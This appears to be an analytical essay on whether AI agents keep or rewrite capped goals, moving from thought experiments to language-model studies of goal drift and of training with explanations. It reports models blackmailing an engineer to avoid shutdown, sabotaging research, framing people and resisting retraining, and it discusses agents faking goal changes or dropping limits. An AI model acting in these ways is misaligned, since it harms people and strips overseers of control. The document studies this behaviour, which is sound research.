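*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses a puzzle about calculations like this one. An agent seems to gain from a new goal only because the new goal makes it behave differently, so why doesn't it behave that way and keep the old goal? The maker of units could leave its cap alone and make some spares. If one unit in a hundred is defective and the agent can't tell which, a run of 10,000 will contain about 9,900 good units, but a run of 10,150 has only a few chances in a million of containing fewer than 10,000 good ones. An ideal planner with a cap of 10,000 would already make the spares, so it would have no need to change its goal.

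Miller and colleagues answer that changing the goal is sometimes part of the best behaviour. In their example, a villain with a gun and a brain scanner will shoot unless his victim really comes to want something else. A bank that lends only to factories whose programs call for at least 15,000 units would create a milder incentive of the same kind. The agent's own design could create one too. If the software shuts down the production line whenever the counter reaches the cap, and the agent can edit the cap but not the shutdown rule, it can make spares only by raising the cap. The figures above fit a case like that. In other cases the cap will probably stay where it is, and the agent will overproduce anyway. It makes little difference which happens to someone who chose 10,000 to keep the factory small.

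### Agents that settle for enough

Designers might hope to avoid both the recounting and the overproduction by building an agent that doesn't look for the best plan. A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong describes one whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose level is 9. Once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility reaches 9, so it has no need to make more or to keep counting the ones it has.

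Armstrong argues that such an agent could easily stop being a satisficer. A *maximiser* always chooses the plan with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

E[U, if a maximiser of U is in charge] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer of U is in charge],

where E stands for the expected value. He makes an exception for cases where others would punish the agent for being a maximiser. So if some plan would satisfy the satisficer, turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser carry out the plan would satisfy it too. For an agent that can rewrite itself, this may be the simpler course.

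The word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for most cases. A satisficer doesn't prefer becoming a maximiser, since it accepts anything that reaches its level. Which acceptable plan it picks depends on how it searches and breaks ties. Arbital's *Other-izing* calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer will approve of either a satisficer or a maximiser as its successor. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, builds only other paperclip maximisers.

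A reader who commented on Armstrong's post gave a case in which a satisficer really would want to become a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer whose level is 9 paperclips, appears on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses them she gets 10. As a satisficer she can't refuse the 9, because they meet her level, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. A maximiser would wait for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Only the maximiser's expectation reaches her level, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the coin lands. She could avoid this by choosing a whole strategy before the show and sticking to it, but then she would be acting as a maximiser anyway.

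Sally's case doesn't apply to an agent with a cap of 9. For that agent, 10 paperclips are worth no more than 9, so its expected value is 8.5 whichever strategy it follows, and it has no reason to rewrite itself. Another commenter pointed out that much depends on where the cap is applied. An agent could cap the expected number of paperclips at 9, as Armstrong's satisficer in effect does, or it could cap the number in each outcome at 9 and then take the average. The first agent would be content with a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of getting 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, because the expected number is 10. The second would value that chance at almost nothing and would rather make nine paperclips. It would therefore object to being replaced by an unlimited maximiser, which would take the gamble.

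So a cap on outcomes is safer from Armstrong's argument than a level of contentment, but it brings back the problem of the 32 paperclips. A range of acceptable outcomes resists change better than either. If an agent's utility is 1 when there are 9 or 10 paperclips and 0 otherwise, it has a positive reason not to become a paperclip maximizer. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* explores a related approach, whose simplest goal is to make the expected value of some quantity equal a given target. This differs from a two-sided target on the outcome. With a target of 10,000, a coin toss between 20,000 units and none would meet the expected-value goal exactly, but an agent with U(n) = −|n − 10,000| would score −10,000 whichever way the coin fell.

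An agent could also get round its limit without changing its own goal or way of choosing. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a lazy AI with a lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working mind and hand it all the work. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they predict that training an AI to put in only moderate effort would produce "something like a surface patch", which would not last once the AI became much more capable and began to modify itself. Their main reason is that pushing towards a goal is a simpler structure for planning than pushing a little, not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder. They base this on their attempts to design such agents on paper. Their prediction is about systems that nobody had built, and the failure of known designs doesn't show that there are no better ones.

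### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom himself lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may deliberately change its final goal. He doesn't discuss caps there, but all four apply to them.

One reason an agent might drop a limit is the memory and computation needed to keep it. If part of a utility function takes a lot of resources to store or use, and is very unlikely ever to make a difference, the agent has a reason to delete it. Suppose designers set a cap of a billion units as a precaution, in a place with enough ore for a million. The number takes up hardly any memory, but the agent has to check it whenever it compares two plans, and might save a little computation by dropping it. If it later found more ore, it would go past a billion units, which would do no harm by its old goal. An agent with a two-sided target would have more to lose. If it thought there was a one in a million chance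 of ending up 10,000 units over, deleting the target would lower its expected utility by 0.01, and it would keep the number if doing so used up less utility than that. A simple cap meant only for unlikely emergencies is therefore the easiest kind of limit for an agent to discard.

An agent may also have preferences about its own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent with the final goal of becoming motivated by compassion. An agent might similarly dislike having arbitrary numbers in its goal. Humeans can accept this as a reason to revise the cap, since it comes from something the agent already wants. Even a very slight dislike would be enough for the agent to remove the cap, since it usually gives up nothing by doing so. But replacing a cap of 10,000 with the 6,000 that customers would buy means giving up 4,000 units, and only a strong dislike would lead the agent to do that. So the dislike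 could easily lead the agent to remove the limit but not to adopt a better one. The agent might keep the limit, though, if it thought that having no limit was just as arbitrary.

In the other two exceptions, an agent may change its goal because of other people or agents, either to make a good impression on those who can see the goal or because others care what it is. Suppose the factory's neighbours fear that it will expand, and there is a 20 per cent chance that they will close it when it has made 4,000 units. Keeping the cap is then worth 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 4,000 = 8,800. If the agent could prove to them that it had adopted a two-sided target of 9,500, and they then left it alone, it would expect about 9,500. It would therefore lower its own limit, a change it would otherwise have resisted, and make the limit stricter too.

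A promise might not work as well. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maker considers promising its programmers that it will respect their welfare. It realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared being turned off, and that they would probably know this. So it changes its utility function instead. When it later becomes powerful enough to ignore them, it doesn't change it back, because it now cares about them. By its original goal, it would have done better to fake the change, so Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for proof that is hard to fake. They also think an agent already far stronger than everyone else would have no reason to change its goal for anyone's benefit.

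An arbitrary number can even be useful in these dealings. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents that must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly can't bear to receive less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. The only reason to prefer $80 to $79 is that it is a dollar more, and an agent might choose such a number because having one gets it a larger share. But if both agents insist on $80, neither gets anything.

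Even if an agent approves every change by the goal it has at the time, the changes can add up to something it would never have accepted at the start. In an example from a preprint of the same paper, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, an agent that wants only paperclips and an agent that wants only thumbtacks form an alliance. To win each other's trust, they both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Then they meet a third, powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because they expect the extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first agent now hates the only thing it originally wanted, although it made both changes willingly.

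Miller and colleagues suggest that when the agent first changed its goal, it should have made itself unwilling to accept any later change that was worse by its original goal. They add that other agents would trust it less if its earlier goals had made its present goal easier to change. An agent could lose a limit in the same gradual way. A factory might accept a joint goal with a supplier whose own goal has no limit, and dropping the factory's limit altogether might then be no worse by the joint goal. An argument that agents protect their present goals doesn't show that an agent will keep its original limit through several rounds of bargaining.

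### Reflection and small quirks

These exceptions all concern an agent that has a definite goal and edits it on purpose. A system that picked up its motives in training may have a mixture of inclinations with no formula to settle conflicts between them. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when such a system begins to reflect on itself, small differences in its early thoughts could decide which of its preferences win. They say they know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a thought they had on a particular day when they were five, six or seven. These people think the same thought might not have come to them later that week, or might not have had the same effect if it had.

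Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how an AI might lose something its developers wanted it to keep. An AI might be curious without being fond of its curiosity. Once it could calculate which enquiries were worth making, it might see curiosity as a crude substitute for the calculation and remove it. People value curiosity for its own sake, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this was not inevitable.

A habit of stopping at ten thousand would be at least as vulnerable. Imagine two systems that behave identically in training, both always stopping there. One has a slight liking for finished tasks and comes to see ten thousand as the point at which its work is complete. The other has a slight liking for efficiency, treats the number as a rough guide to how much people need, and replaces it with its own estimate. Neither outcome is a mistake on the Humean view, so that view gives us no way to predict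 which will occur.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI reflecting on itself would eventually stop making changes. An AI that wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would notice that wanting them led to more of them, and would see nothing to correct. It would have a reason to improve bad predictions, though, because accurate ones help with almost any goal. On this account, the persistence claim may be true of a system that has finished revising itself and still has its limit, but it is much less secure for one that has only started.

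The argument shows that quirks could determine the outcome, but not that they usually would. The childhood memories are weak evidence because people like to find turning points in their own lives. Someone who missed one formative thought might also have reached a similar view through another. The argument also assumes that the system is free to revise itself. If developers keep control of retraining, they may notice a quirk before it determines the outcome, but only if it shows up in the system's behavior.

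The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives further reasons for doubt in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Developers first train today's models on vast amounts of human writing, so the models probably have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on. Evolution could not have made people care about spreading their genes as such, because people had no concept of genetic fitness until recently. If human concepts shape an AI's motives from the start, its quirks may be closer to human ones. Carlsmith also notes that training in good behaviour has so far carried over fairly well to new situations, and that people who treat bad surprises as evidence should treat good ones as evidence too. He still expects AI motives to be strange in some ways, and thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on them to keep systems smarter than people from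 seeking power.

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argues that AIs will have to extend human concepts to new cases, and should be able and inclined to do so in ways people would endorse on reflection. Such an AI would be more likely to ask why its designers wanted it to stop. If they had chosen a limit of ten thousand paperclips for safety, it would keep to that limit even if it thought the exact figure was arbitrary.

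Carlsmith mainly suggests that safety should depend mostly on motives about actions, not long-term outcomes. An AI might simply refuse to take certain steps, such as disabling the people who supervise it, whatever the consequences. The maker of units would then have a rule against making another unit after the ten-thousandth, or against editing its own goal, instead of a utility function over totals. It wouldn't build spares to make its total more certain, because it wouldn't be aiming at any particular total. A quirk in what it wanted for the distant future would also do less damage if it kept to the rule. But Carlsmith accepts that an agent with other aims may look for the nearest course of action that its rules don't forbid. If the rule covered only what the agent made itself, it could hire another factory to make the rest.

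## Language models given a number or a value to hold: what experiments show

The maker of units is imaginary, but researchers have given language models numbers and goals to hold over long tasks. This evidence is indirect, because a target in a prompt is not a final goal. A model that follows one probably does so because it was trained to follow instructions, so the number is more like a customer's order for ten thousand units. Whether the model keeps or drops the number therefore doesn't settle whether agents protect their final goals. But the persistence claim also assumes that a cap governs the agent's conduct and isn't just a line in a specification, and experiments can test that assumption.

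### Keeping a quantity at a set level

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on tasks modelled on how an animal's body keeps its internal conditions stable. In the simplest task, a program tracks one quantity that has a target level. At each step the model chooses how many units to add, if any, then the program adds a random whole number between −5 and 3. If the model adds nothing, the quantity falls by one per step on average. The model earns a point for each unit it adds, but whenever the quantity is more than ten away from the target, the model loses ten points for every unit of that distance.

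The model has to keep the level within a range on either side of the target, and it gains almost nothing by overshooting. It must add about 100 units over the 100 steps just to keep the level steady. Finishing at the top of the permitted range would let it add about ten more units, for ten extra points, while a single step at eleven units above the target would lose it 110 points.

In a harder version, the model looks after two such quantities at once. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each task ten times per model, for a hundred steps each time, and showed the model its whole history and its separate scores. In some runs the models did well throughout. In many others they behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then fell into a pattern that ignored the scores, such as adding more and more to a quantity already past its target. They could wait and add nothing with one quantity but had trouble doing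 so with two, even though neither quantity affected the other.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser, which pushes one measure up without limit. They also suggest a more mundane cause, a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern its earlier answers set. The second explanation fits the rest of their results better. When the task was to harvest a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini tended to take too little and often settled into pointless oscillations, which is not what we would expect of a system with a hidden unlimited goal.

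In another task, the models chose two numbers at each step that could add up to no more than ten. The program rejected any answer that broke this rule, but the models rarely, if ever, gave one. They could keep to that limit by doing the same thing at every step, whereas holding a quantity at a level requires them to change what they are doing once it gets there. A cap of 10,000 on a factory's total output also requires a change, because the agent has to make a unit 10,000 times and then stop.

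Models can also keep working after they have a good enough answer. *SimulCost* (2026) tested language models on choosing settings for physics simulations, where every attempt used more computation. Some models reached an acceptable result early and kept searching for the best one, although they had been warned about the computation this would use. This resembles Bostrom's agent recounting its 32 paperclips, except that recounting serves the agent's goal, while the extra searching made these models do worse at their task. Experts who read the logs also found models that stopped too soon and missed a solution that needed less computation, so the problem was more poor judgement about when to stop than a steady tendency to continue.

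### Holding a goal through a long task

Other experiments give the model a goal and then put it under pressure to pursue something else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a fictional investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news stories and emails containing arguments for the other aim, but no order to change. The drift score measures how far this pressure reduced the share of its budget that the model invested in line with its goal. A fall from 80 per cent to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2, and the maximum is 1.

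When the goal was stated plainly, models told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Arike and colleagues then added a few sentences telling the model that this was its "one and only goal", and that it should spend its whole budget on it and ignore the other consideration completely. These sentences nearly eliminated the drift, though they gave no reason for the goal, only emphasis and clearer instructions.

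While designing the experiment, Arike and colleagues noticed that messages meant to draw models away from their goal worked best when they appealed to the helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty that developers train into models. An email explaining that higher profits would help pension funds moved the models more than a blunt demand did. A goal given without reasons was therefore most vulnerable to an argument from something the model already valued.

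A second experiment used a goal closer to a cap. The model had to minimise emissions, but first it had to pursue profit until the fund met some condition, such as a value above $5 billion. It then had to notice that the condition had been met, sell the polluting shares and go back to minimising emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well even after 64 simulated quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process), and its purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. All the models were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

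To find out why the models drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the text was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with meaningless text, drift grew with the number of replies replaced. They concluded that models copy the pattern of their earlier behavior, though most of the correlations supporting this conclusion were not statistically significant.

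Newer models hold their goals more steadily. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, all since superseded. Apart from GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, every model kept its goal for 30 steps under pressure, with only minor fluctuations. But when a newer model took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, it often drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In the hardest version, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly but did not sell the old shares, so stating a limit correctly is evidently not enough to make a system act on it.

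Menon and colleagues also tested a goal that few people would endorse, putting insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a hospital emergency room queue. The administration sent messages urging the models to put the sickest first, and critically ill patients had a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models kept to the insurance rule anyway. The patients were fictional, and some transcripts elsewhere in the study showed models recognizing that they were in a test, so we can infer little about how they would treat real patients. Still, a model can evidently stick to a goal that would fail Korsgaard's test of reflection.

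Two further tests show that these goals are not much like final goals. When a system prompt to maximise profits was followed by a message to minimise emissions, the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did what the message asked. An agent doesn't usually give up a final goal on request. In the other test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt halfway through, and Qwen3 and the standard Claude model carried on with the old goal. They may have been protecting that goal, but they may also have missed the change or simply continued what they had been doing.

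*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that drift is hard to catch because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. Its remedy is a second model trained to watch the first and correct it as it works. Drift from a number is easier to catch than drift from a value, because anyone with a reliable counter can see when a factory exceeds a limit of 10,000 units, whereas it is much harder to say at which purchase an investment fund stopped taking emissions into account.

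### Training a model on reasons

Training is a better place than prompts to look for something like a final goal, since developers use it to give a model values meant to last across every task. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a document it calls a constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. The company mostly explains the values it wants Claude to have, rather than only giving it rules, and hopes Claude will agree with them on reflection. This resembles Korsgaard's requirement that agents endorse their ends. But because training also shapes how Claude reflects on its values, Claude's agreement is weak evidence that they are right, though it might still make them more stable.

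Earlier work at Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations make a difference. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

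| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More cases with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

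The second and third rows both show a model refusing to do wrong in situations much like the test. They differ in that the researchers told the model to think about honesty, established norms and its own uncertainty when generating the examples for the third row. They deleted that instruction before training, but the resulting reasoning stayed in the examples.

The advice in the last row is less like the test, because a person faces the dilemma and the model only has to respond thoughtfully. Claude wrote the advice and then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, barely better than with no extra training, so the subject of the conversations had little effect by itself. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misconduct. Training on cases like the test had lowered the misconduct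 rate on the test without improving results on separate audits.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, in which the narrator explains why the AIs act as they do. In one set of experiments, training on both cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement persisted through further reinforcement learning.

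These results are good evidence that the content of the examples matters, but weaker evidence that the reasons caused the improvement. The examples with better reasoning were also better written and gave more careful answers, and any of these differences might have helped. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models improved faster on the test when their training included more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools they had no use for, which added variety but no reasons.

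Reasoning alone does not make a model behave well either. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that decided on blackmail after reasoning that its primary goal was to serve American interests and that it could not do so once decommissioned. This is decent reasoning about means to a given end. After training on advice, the model had learned to weigh things other than the goal in its prompt. It considered the same blackmail and rejected it, partly on the ground that a legitimate company decision to replace it did not entitle it to resist.

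The trained models also seem not to have fully absorbed the explanations. They gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks and when they asked "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that a model does not completely identify with the character it has learned about, and they found the gap even in the more advanced Claude Opus 4.5.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was more pessimistic about alignment training in general. Lindsey works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow settings. This doesn't contradict Kutasov and colleagues, whose training on test-like cases also generalized poorly, but it makes their successes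 look harder to repeat across everything a model does. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In the advice experiment, the model wrote its explanations for a reader. As models do more of their thinking unseen, a good explanation is weaker evidence of what produced the behaviour.

### Whether an explained number would last longer

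Kutasov and colleagues give some reason to expect trained values to last better when they come with explanations. A plausible reason is that an explanation connects one kind of conduct to considerations, such as honesty, that also apply in situations the training never covered. A model trained only on examples of refusing blackmail, without explanations, has less to guide it when it has an incentive to falsify a report.

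It is less clear that training a model on the reasons for a limit would help it hold an arbitrary number. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop at ten thousand units and explains that factories should not expand without limit. The explanation might carry over well to other products, and the model might reliably stop somewhere. But the explanation supports 10,400 as well as 10,000, so a model that had absorbed it might be more willing to move the number than one that had only learned to stop there, especially if training had also made it dislike arbitrariness. In the prompt experiments, clear instructions without reasons often worked well.

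None of these studies trained models to hold the same number with and without an explanation. A useful experiment would train three copies of a model to stop at ten thousand, giving the first no explanation, the second a good explanation and the third a silly one, such as that ten thousand is lucky. Researchers could then see which copies kept the limit during long tasks and when someone argued against it. If the silly explanation worked as well as the good one, any benefit would come from having any explanation at all.

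Even a clear win for the good explanation would not settle the philosophical dispute. A rationalist about ends could say that the model had recognised a genuine reason. A Humean could say that the explanation had tied the number to other things the model already valued, so more of its motives now supported keeping it. Both would predict the same behaviour. Experiments have also found that models sometimes try to stop retraining from changing their values, but that shows only how firmly they hold them. Most of the models in the emergency room kept putting insured patients first, and their persistence does not justify the rule.
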